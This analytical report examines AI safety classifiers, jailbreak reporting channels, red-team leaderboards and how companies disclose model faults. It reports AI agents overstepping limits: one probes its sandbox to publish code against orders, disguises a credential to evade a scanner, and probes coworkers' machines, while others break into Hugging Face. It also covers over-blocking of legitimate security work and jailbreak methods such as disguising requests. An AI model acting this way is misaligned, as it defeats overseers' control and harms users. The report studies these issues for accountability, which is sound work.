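Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 stops 15 more attacks and blocks 891 more harmless requests, or about 59 for each extra attack stopped. Lowering it again to 30 stops only four more attacks and blocks another 495 harmless requests for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad an attack would be and how much a blocked user loses. Blocked users lose less because the fallback model still gives them an answer, so a low threshold is easier to justify than it would be if their requests were refused.

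The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. An attacker who disguises a request makes it look closer to the harmless end of the scale, and with a wider margin it has to look more harmless to get through. Anthropic uses the same diagram to classify jailbreaks by the behaviour they obtain. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks obtain behaviour that the safeguards exist to prevent, while minor jailbreaks obtain only behaviour within the margin or, sometimes, behaviour of ambiguous risk.

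Anthropic labelled every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June "minor". The label is useful because someone can get past a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. But the number of minor jailbreaks depends partly on the width of the margin. If a developer widens it, the classifier blocks requests it used to permit, and getting one of them through now counts as a jailbreak. A long list of minor jailbreaks may therefore reflect a cautious developer more than a weak safeguard, and a developer could shorten the list by narrowing the margin.

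### The cost to legitimate users

Security researchers complained about Fable 5 before its withdrawal. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, who wrote that the model rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, told TechCrunch that a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic later listed secure coding as a benign use, so by its definition that block was probably an error.

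A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US said legitimate security prompts triggered the fallback significantly more often than the "roughly 5% false-positive rate" they believed Anthropic had reported. The launch figure also included correct blocks, and because it was an average over all sessions, it is a poor guide to how often the most affected users were interrupted. If one session in fifty is security work, the classifiers could interrupt every one of those sessions and add only two percentage points to the overall rate.

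Anthropic had warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests. After the model returned, the benchmarking group BridgeMind reran its coding tests. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the model's score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 on debugging and from 73.6 to 38.4 on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). BridgeMind blamed guardrails that diverted too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody had independently verified the results, and Anthropic had not publicly responded.

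If BridgeMind is right about the cause, its new scores partly measure Opus 4.8. But diversion to Opus alone would explain the debugging score of 25.9 only if Opus is very bad at these tasks. If every task went to Opus, 25.9 is its own score. If some still went to Fable and turned out as well as before, Opus must have scored even lower on the rest. That is surprisingly poor for a model that Anthropic calls highly capable. BridgeMind's tests may have counted some blocked tasks as failures, as Anthropic did when safeguards interrupted Fable 5 on two later benchmarks. If every blocked task scored zero and the others went as before, blocks on about 70% of the debugging tasks and 48% of the refactoring tasks would produce the reported scores. The results suggest that many of BridgeMind's test tasks were blocked, but they can't show how often an ordinary programmer was interrupted.

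The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that tests run without the classifiers measure a model the public can't use, but scores obtained with them may be out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusts a setting. It recommends that evaluators report the performance developers can count on in practice as well as a model's peak score.

Anthropic can make that comparison easily, because it sells the same weights with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. In the Fable run, Opus 4.8 completed the tasks that the cyber safeguards diverted. The gap of about five points is a reasonable estimate of how much the safeguards lower the score on that test, although some of it may be chance. Customers would have learned much more from a similar pair of scores for Fable 5, before and after its return, than from the general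 warning they received.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the trade-off. He argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable without broad safeguards, so the practical alternative to a model that falls back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. The argument is persuasive for most users, who get a better model for most of their work. It is weaker for security specialists, who may pay Fable's higher price and still get Opus for the work they bought it for.

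Anthropic offers those specialists other routes. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it announced that Mythos 5 would power Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests repairs, and that the company would expand its Cyber Verification Program for vetted defenders. These arrangements partly replace judging the request with judging the person, as high-risk work requires. They suit organisations better than individuals, since Claude Security is for Enterprise customers and the verification programme requires an application.

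### Later loosening

The cyber safeguards became less intrusive with Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. To measure the effect on defensive work, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and compared how many each set of classifiers blocked. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's.

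The same announcement describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't quite the same as fewer interventions. Part of the reduction comes from the decision to permit vulnerability finding in source code. Suppose, for illustration, that the old classifier intervened 100 times, and 40 of those interventions stopped vulnerability finding that Anthropic wanted to block at the time. Permitting that work would cut interventions by 40% without making the classifier more accurate.

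The baseline for the 60% figure is also unclear. Anthropic's announcement compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", while the system card compares it with Fable 5 at launch. If the baseline is the stricter classifier from July, some of the improvement only reverses the increase in false positives that came when the model was redeployed.

Anthropic's biology figure also changed meaning. In August, the company reported an 85% cut in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it gave the same figure for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. According to the August account, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of rules that separates blocked from permitted content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. They consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Then they checked that it would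 still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

That process can make a classifier more accurate as well as change its threshold. In the invented table above, a developer that only raises the threshold blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more attacks. A developer with a better classifier might block 95 attacks and only 200 harmless requests. Readers can tell which has happened only if the company reports both error rates before and after the change, instead of describing one of them with a vague phrase like "generally trigger".

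Under Fable 5.1, requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and searches of compiled binaries still went to Opus models. Under Fable 5.2, most of Anthropic's applications still send blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, although the company now also sells Opus 5.5. Each time Anthropic improves the main model and leaves the fallback unchanged, a user whose harmless request is blocked by mistake gets a model that is further behind the main one.

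### How much to reveal

Published categories let users check a safeguard against the company's own rules. A programmer whose debugging request is blocked can tell that the block was probably unintended, and a critic can argue that penetration testing belongs in a different category. Outside testers also need the rules to know whether they have bypassed a safeguard.

The same list helps attackers, who can see which activities Anthropic means to allow and try to present their work as one of them. The outside testers showed that this can partly work against Fable 5.1 when they split forbidden tasks into permitted pieces. But attackers could learn much of what is on the list by trial and error, because every block comes with a notice. Details such as the exact threshold, the training examples or the wording of requests that got through would help attackers more, and honest users have little need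 for them.

A developer can make trial and error harder by hiding the safeguard itself, as Anthropic briefly did. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes this safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. When Fable 5 detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it would deliberately give a weaker answer. Users could see when cyber and biology requests went to another model, but this intervention was "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

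Researchers objected within hours of the launch on 9 June. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling and underhand to take away his access to the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy, because Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering others from doing the same.

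Anthropic defended the restriction more than its secrecy. In the system card, it wrote that it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that automatic enforcement would avoid helping those most willing to break them. Secrecy probably made enforcement more effective, because a user who saw no block might waste days on a poor answer instead of rewording the request or switching to another model.

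An honest researcher whom the safeguard wrongly flagged would waste just as many days. They would mistake the weak answer for the best the model could do and might publish a misleading evaluation of it. They also couldn't report the error, so Anthropic wouldn't get the complaints that normally help a company correct a classifier. The 0.03% figure doesn't show how serious this problem was, because it estimates the share of all requests the safeguard would affect, whether rightly or wrongly.

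Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. On 11 June, Anthropic updated the system card to describe a visible fallback to an Opus model. The change addressed the objection to secrecy, but Anthropic kept the restriction, so Howard's complaint about unequal access still applied.

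Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard in its system card from the start, but users were not told when it affected their own work, and a general description in a long document is a poor substitute for that notice. Fable 5's cyber safeguards do notify users, and their categories have been public since July. The information still missing is mostly about error rates, which a developer has much less reason to keep secret. Knowing that a classifier wrongly blocks 4% of debugging requests would barely help an attacker get past it, but it would help a company decide whether to build on the model.

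## How outsiders report vulnerabilities and test the repairs

As a major investor in Anthropic with access to the White House, Amazon easily got a hearing for its finding about Fable 5. Researchers without such contacts have to use the developer's reporting channel, and most developers have none for jailbreaks. Checking a repair is also difficult, because outsiders need access to both the old and new safeguards to see what changed.

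### Reporting channels and their terms

Anthropic runs two programmes with almost opposite rules. It promised the newer one when it brought Fable 5 back (Quartz, 2026), and opened it in July on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. The programme accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who compared the industry's reporting channels in August 2026, write that anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other companies whose models have the same flaw. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

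Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the older programme's terms, dated March 2026. The programme pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Researchers have to apply and sign an NDA. Anthropic then gives them the harmful questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer, and free access to a version of its most advanced model with the current classifiers. Anthropic grades the answers against an internal rubric, at its sole discretion. Participants may say that they are taking part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit.

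OpenAI also has a bounty for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction. Participants apply and sign an NDA that covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI's general bug bounty for ChatGPT did not accept jailbreaks in July 2026, according to the security specialist Chema Alonso in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026).

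| Channel | What it accepts | Payment | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | Jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | None | The finding, once Anthropic has agreed the timing |
| Anthropic, biological | Universal jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Nothing about the jailbreak without consent |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | A bounty | Nothing about the findings without consent |
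| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Conventional security flaws, where a programme exists; no jailbreaks | – | – |

Google directs people to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found a thumbs-down button that gives no acknowledgement and a legal form with a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither has a place to describe a technique rather than a single bad answer. SpaceXAI gives an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, but a report that serious deserved an answer.

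### The case for secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's cyber programme is more open than its biological one because the government's action against Fable 5 put pressure on the company, not because the risks differ. The timing supports their view, but there is also a good reason for more secrecy about biology. Software owners can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model has found, whereas instructions for making a pathogen remain useful to whoever has them, even after the developer repairs the model. The biology test questions are also sensitive because they indicate what a weapon-maker needs to know.

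Publishing a jailbreak can be risky even after a repair, because attackers can adapt the underlying method. FAR.AI, the research non-profit that Gleave runs, built its tests largely from published jailbreaks. Its testers expected the exact prompts to work poorly, because companies patch prompts that circulate widely, so they adapted the methods instead (*AI Security Leaderboard*).

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this and object mainly to NDAs that never expire. Even after the repair, a researcher under a current NDA can't say in general terms that a jailbreak existed, and it isn't clear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same flaw. Some researchers already prefer to publish on X. Users of the forum Hacker News criticised OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 on similar grounds, and one wrote that an NDA was "a lot to ask". This is thin evidence that capable people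 stay away because of NDAs, but if they do, strict secrecy causes some of the uncontrolled publication it is meant to prevent.

According to the same essay, Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher may have an incentive to sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. Anthropic's cyber programme is a legitimate channel, but it does not pay researchers.

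A complaint from December 2026 supports both sides. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes a researcher who worked with colleagues at CERT, Carnegie Mellon's center for coordinated disclosure. In July they described seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported those two, and Anthropic marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's IPO, he retried one, and exactly the same prompts still worked. He says the company didn't answer his reports.

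If he had published the full prompts when Anthropic called the flaw resolved, he would have given attackers a working technique. But he could warn the public that the repair had failed only because no NDA stopped him. This is his own account, and a newer Claude model may have reopened a flaw that Anthropic had fixed in an older one, though users would be exposed in either case.

### Who sets the severity and the repair date

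FAR.AI has personal contacts at most large developers, but Gleave's experience of reporting to them is still mixed. The companies listen, but they contest the severity of findings, set repair dates on their own, and don't guarantee that they will act. Software researchers can put pressure on a slow vendor by setting a publication date, but a researcher who has signed an open-ended NDA has no comparable leverage.

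Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that fear of lawsuits makes companies reluctant to acknowledge reports, since a written record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who raised this problem in general terms in 2024, but they have no direct evidence that it explains why any particular report went unacknowledged. They say understaffed safety teams could also be the cause.

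Both have an interest in the outcome. FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI before release and for governments afterwards, so it could expect work from the independent body they propose. However, their description of the NDAs is easy to check, and they quote the sentence from Anthropic's terms accurately. They say that bounty also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic mentions only biological threats in the terms.

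They ask developers for several changes that need no new institution:

- NDAs should allow a general description after the repair, and should let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.
- Companies should publish their severity rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overrules the expert, its leadership should have to approve the decision, and the company should count it in published statistics.
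- Reporting channels should be open all year and cover many kinds of harm.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse. It would accept a report, grade it, notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish and would release figures on how long each model's repairs took.

Longpre and others had made similar proposals in 2025 in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They asked for standard flaw reports with rules of engagement for researchers, broad disclosure programmes, and shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected. They also wanted a legal safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith. This protection matters for jailbreak research because trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks the developer's usage policy.

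A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for every major model, which would make it an attractive target for thieves, and each additional company it notified could leak the technique. The embargo is also harder to design than in software, because it might end while variants of the jailbreak still worked. These problems are reasons to limit what the clearinghouse stores and publishes, but the case for having one seems stronger, because a researcher with a technique that works on four companies' models may currently have to negotiate with each company separately.

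### Sharing between companies

The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement under which its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks and other threats. A researcher who reports a flaw to one member can therefore reach the others, but only if that company recognises that the flaw may affect its rivals and chooses to tell them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to exchange data on jailbreaks and repairs routinely, and to publish how much they use the agreement. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a repair at one company leads to repairs at the others.

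A warning sent through the Forum wouldn't necessarily reach SpaceXAI, which isn't a listed member. FAR.AI avoided this problem by sending its unredacted test results directly to the frontier companies before publication. It also offers them on request to governments, safety institutes and established security researchers. Large organisations can share results this way more easily than individuals can.

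### Pliny's claim about Fable 5

Within days of Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards on cyber and chemistry topics. He posted screenshots and a file he described as the model's system prompt. Anthropic rejected the claim, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company's reason was that Pliny hadn't bypassed the separate classifiers that guard high-risk subjects.

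The two sides were probably using the word "jailbreak" differently. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* explains that companies tend to count only a complete and reliable bypass, while researchers often count any output the model was designed to withhold. In July, Anthropic used a broader definition than the one it had relied on in June. It defined jailbreaks as unusual prompts that bypass a model's safeguards and unblock unwanted behaviour, and listed safety training among those safeguards. If Pliny got past the safety training with requests that the classifiers didn't block, he may have found what Anthropic now calls a minor jailbreak.

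A referee could have settled most of this with the full transcripts and Anthropic's logs. They would first have needed to establish whether Fable 5 or the fallback model wrote the answers. They could then have checked whether the answers were accurate, whether the classifiers were meant to block them, and whether weaker models gave the same help. The supposed system prompt would have been irrelevant, because Anthropic doesn't treat revealing it as a safeguard failure.

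Daily Security Review found no independent verification of either side's position, so readers had to decide whom to trust. The title of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) presents the jailbreak as fact. The same disagreement over what counts as a jailbreak had far greater consequences for the Amazon finding. Officials treated that finding as a serious bypass, but Moussouris did not consider it a jailbreak at all, according to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*.

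Pliny could now report the cyber part of his claim through Anthropic's HackerOne programme, though Anthropic would still judge it. The chemistry part doesn't fit the published scope of either of Anthropic's programmes.

### Government tests of Fable 5

Anthropic's redeployment notice quotes a favourable verdict from CAISI, a US testing body, on Fable 5's old and new safeguards. Anthropic, the company under test, chose which words to quote, and they include no success rate or description of the attacks.

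CAISI's verdict is harder to interpret because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the export controls and was about to lift them. A favourable report helped the department justify lifting the controls. But praise for the old safeguards was awkward for the department, which had just forced the model offline after learning of a way round them, so that part of the verdict is unlikely to have been written to suit the department.

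The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards a universal jailbreak before the launch, but that work predates the new classifier.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, about two weeks after the model's return, and published its methods in much greater detail. The testers collected and adapted 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some contain the harmful request, while others disguise it, add supporting context or follow up on the first answer. The testers tried 1,000 random combinations, out of more than 100 million possible ones, and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

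They tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every combination would have cost too much, so they narrowed the attacks in three stages.

1. Each attack faced eight requests per field and had to succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 other requests in that field and had to succeed on at least half.
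3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests. Those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks for that model and field.

Automated graders counted an answer as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful information the testers expected.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
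|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weak models. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one field, so the $58 figure, which assumes random search, makes Grok look harder to attack than it is. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a cost of $24 for cybersecurity alone. These costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

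The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are impressive, but they don't rule out working attacks. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random attacks means that probably fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations work, which could still be as many as 300,000 out of 100 million. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports that the two models "did not fail once", but the test was for universal jailbreaks, so an attack that worked on a third of the requests in a field wouldn't have counted.

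The automated graders also made the threshold stricter than 75%. FAR.AI staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those rates, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the last stage. In biology the graders missed about a third of successes, so even a perfect attack would score about 67% on average. The miss rate presumably varies between attacks, since some passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. *AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that the true number of jailbreaks may be higher and argues that this doesn't affect the comparison between models. This is probably true of the ranking, but the zeros in biology are weak evidence that none of the attacks tested was a universal jailbreak.

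A fixed set of attacks also doesn't show how a model holds up against people who adapt their attacks to its replies. FAR.AI left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack to its target because they cost much more to run, although it says they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The test is therefore least informative about the two models that passed. It also used ordinary chat requests rather than long tasks in which a model operates tools, although such tasks matter more for cyberattacks.

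Another gap is that the test leaves out ambiguous requests. For half of the set, the testers avoided harmful requests that someone could rephrase innocently, and for the other half they chose requests with obvious harmful intent. This makes scoring much less ambiguous. But the Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards by presenting a security review as ordinary repair work, and the test can't show whether the new classifier handles requests like that.

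FAR.AI's work for OpenAI is a conflict of interest because OpenAI's model was one of the two that passed. Anthropic's model did equally well, and critics have a lot to examine in the published method. However, FAR.AI redacted operational details of the successful attacks and held some attacks back from the test.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, the security firm whose prompt injection tests Anthropic uses, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own results, in December 2026. The tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models in its first days. Its chemical and biological benchmarks cover 54 models and measure how likely a single attempt is to break a model's safeguards.

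| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because a model could fail on 3% of attempts and still have no universal jailbreak if each attack worked on only a few requests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the tracker also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. In the tracker's prompt injection test, which allows 15 attacks, Gemini 4 Argon failed 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time.

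Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions with cash prizes, in which people adapt to what they see. In a challenge held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and broke the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. Because most participants never succeeded and a skilled minority succeeded repeatedly, the average rate doesn't describe either group. To estimate its exposure, a company needs to know how many skilled people are trying to break its safeguards.

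Once Gray Swan turns these attacks into a benchmark, the set is static again until the next update. The firm keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking individual items.

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. But it has commercial ties, including with Nvidia, whose models it scores and with which it developed 12 new safety benchmarks. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so the partnership evidently didn't guarantee a good score.

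Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents another new index, which combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the top score. The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Like FAR.AI's requests, it avoids the disputed area between attack and defence, where the Amazon finding lay.

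### Testing one model before and after a repair

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 only after its return, so its results can't show what the July classifier changed. Gray Swan publishes one report per model release, which isn't designed to isolate the effect of a repair either. CAISI examined both sets of safeguards, but the verdict Anthropic quotes doesn't measure the difference between them. The closest public example of an outside retest is the researcher who tried his old prompts on Claude again, and that covers only one technique.

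FAR.AI compared two versions of Grok, and the result shows why a retest should cover more than the flaw that prompted the repair. The expert-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the newer model had as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. A retest of biology alone would have shown a clear improvement, though the graders had a high miss rate in that field.

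Anthropic has itself run a better-controlled comparison, though of safeguard settings rather than a repair. In October 2026, it gave Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage cyber challenges, five times each under each setting. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that with the ordinary safeguards, the classifiers blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. With the settings for verified defenders, they blocked 46 trials and the model completed the other four. With the settings for approved attack-testing teams, they blocked none and the model completed 34. Because the model and tasks stayed the same, the safeguards almost certainly caused the difference. Ten challenges are too few for a precise rate, and the test apparently didn't include attempts to disguise the requests.

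Outsiders can't compare a repaired model with the earlier version unless the company helps, because a company that hosts its own model replaces the old safeguards for everyone at once. The company would have to keep the old version available to testers for a few weeks. That seems feasible for Anthropic, which already gives participants in its biological bug bounty their own access to a model and its classifiers.

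Suppose testers ran the same 500 attacks against both versions, and 60 got past the old safeguards and eight got past the new ones. If five of those eight had also beaten the old version, the repair stopped 55 attacks, missed five and let through three that used to fail. Repeating those three would show whether they succeeded by chance or because of a new weakness. The testers could also run a few hundred harmless coding requests on both versions to estimate the false-positive rates, which Anthropic left out of its notice.

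## How disclosure differs between companies

Anthropic's notice for Fable 5 concerned a product the public was already using. Most of OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 concern models that only its own staff had run, so outsiders had little chance of noticing the faults first. Disclosures also differ in purpose. An incident report describes what a model did and how the company stopped it, while an explanation of why a model is returning to service also has to cover what the company changed and what could still go wrong.

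### Faults that users saw first

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users noticed within days. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, published a brief explanation the next day and a longer one on 2 May. It traced the fault to a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. It also admitted that some of its expert testers had found the model slightly off before the release, but that it had released the update anyway because test scores and trial users' reactions were good.

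OpenAI explained the cause fully, and more candidly than it had to, but gave no figure for how often the model flattered people. The remaining risk was still fairly easy to describe, because millions of people already knew how the restored version behaved. Restoring an earlier version is about as close as an AI company gets to an exact repair, provided the earlier version didn't have the same fault.

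xAI could be similarly specific about its chatbot Grok, because the faults were in written instructions and not in the weights. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. xAI explained that somebody had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish the instructions, review changes more strictly and monitor the bot around the clock. In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. A few days later xAI apologised and blamed outdated code, active for 16 hours, that had made the bot echo extremist posts by X users. It said it had removed the code and that the underlying model was not at fault.

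The measures xAI promised in May evidently didn't prevent a second fault in the same part of the system. A list of new controls in a redeployment notice is a statement of intent, and readers can judge it only if the company later reports whether the controls worked.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's post of 20 July 2026 describes a model that works on one problem for hours or days. OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that this model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. In a later internal test, it entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post results only on Slack, the company's chat tool, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on the public code site GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep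 it off the internet, and then submitted its work.

OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. OpenAI could not undo the leak by changing its model afterwards. The leaked material was harmless, but a leak of confidential data would have been just as irreversible.

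In a second case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was no longer enough, because each might look acceptable even when together they led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

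These examples give readers a good idea of what the fault allows, but the post's quantitative evidence is much weaker. To test the new monitor, OpenAI reconstructed "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran them again with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of situations, the number of actions or the share caught. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the model may not misbehave in the same way on a second run. A replay without misbehavior could therefore mean that the retraining worked or that the model happened to act differently that time. Running each situation many times and publishing the counts would have distinguished between these explanations with fairly little extra work.

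OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be of low severity, and its examples let readers check that judgement. In one, the model explored its user's other machines and tried to enter other employees' machines, with no good reason for doing either. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. The second example looks worse than low-severity if one grades what the model attempted rather than the outcome, although the damage would have been confined to one machine.

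In the post, OpenAI doesn't say when staff first saw the behaviour, when it paused access or exactly when it restored access. It says only that redeployment began "several weeks ago" and that it has seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since. It names no outside tester and doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred. Because every user was an employee and the company was monitoring the sessions, it could have reported the number of serious interventions per thousand sessions before and after the repair.

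The claim about no serious circumvention also deserves some caution because a company can observe a circumvention only where its monitors are running and somebody reads the alerts. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know until a week later, so the company was only just finding out when it published the post. The break-in doesn't contradict the claim, because the agents were running without the usual guardrails.

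### GPT-6 Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in led OpenAI to a wider pause, in which it stopped certain training runs for two weeks and deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also attributes this caution to early evidence about a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI had written that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

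OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model on 3 September. This was a delayed launch rather than a redeployment, since Astra had never been publicly available. The document still has to cover most of what a redeployment notice would, because it explains why OpenAI now considers a model it had held back safe to offer.

OpenAI has disclosed more about what an attacker could gain from Astra than Anthropic did about Fable 5. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it built an attack that took over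 a computer when its browser opened a file. Readers can tell from these results that a jailbreak of Astra would be serious if it unlocked these abilities, whatever technique it used.

The evidence about safeguards is harder to use. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. These figures cover only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also runs classifiers that can stop a request the model would have answered, but its post doesn't include a figure for the model and classifiers combined, or the number of tests.

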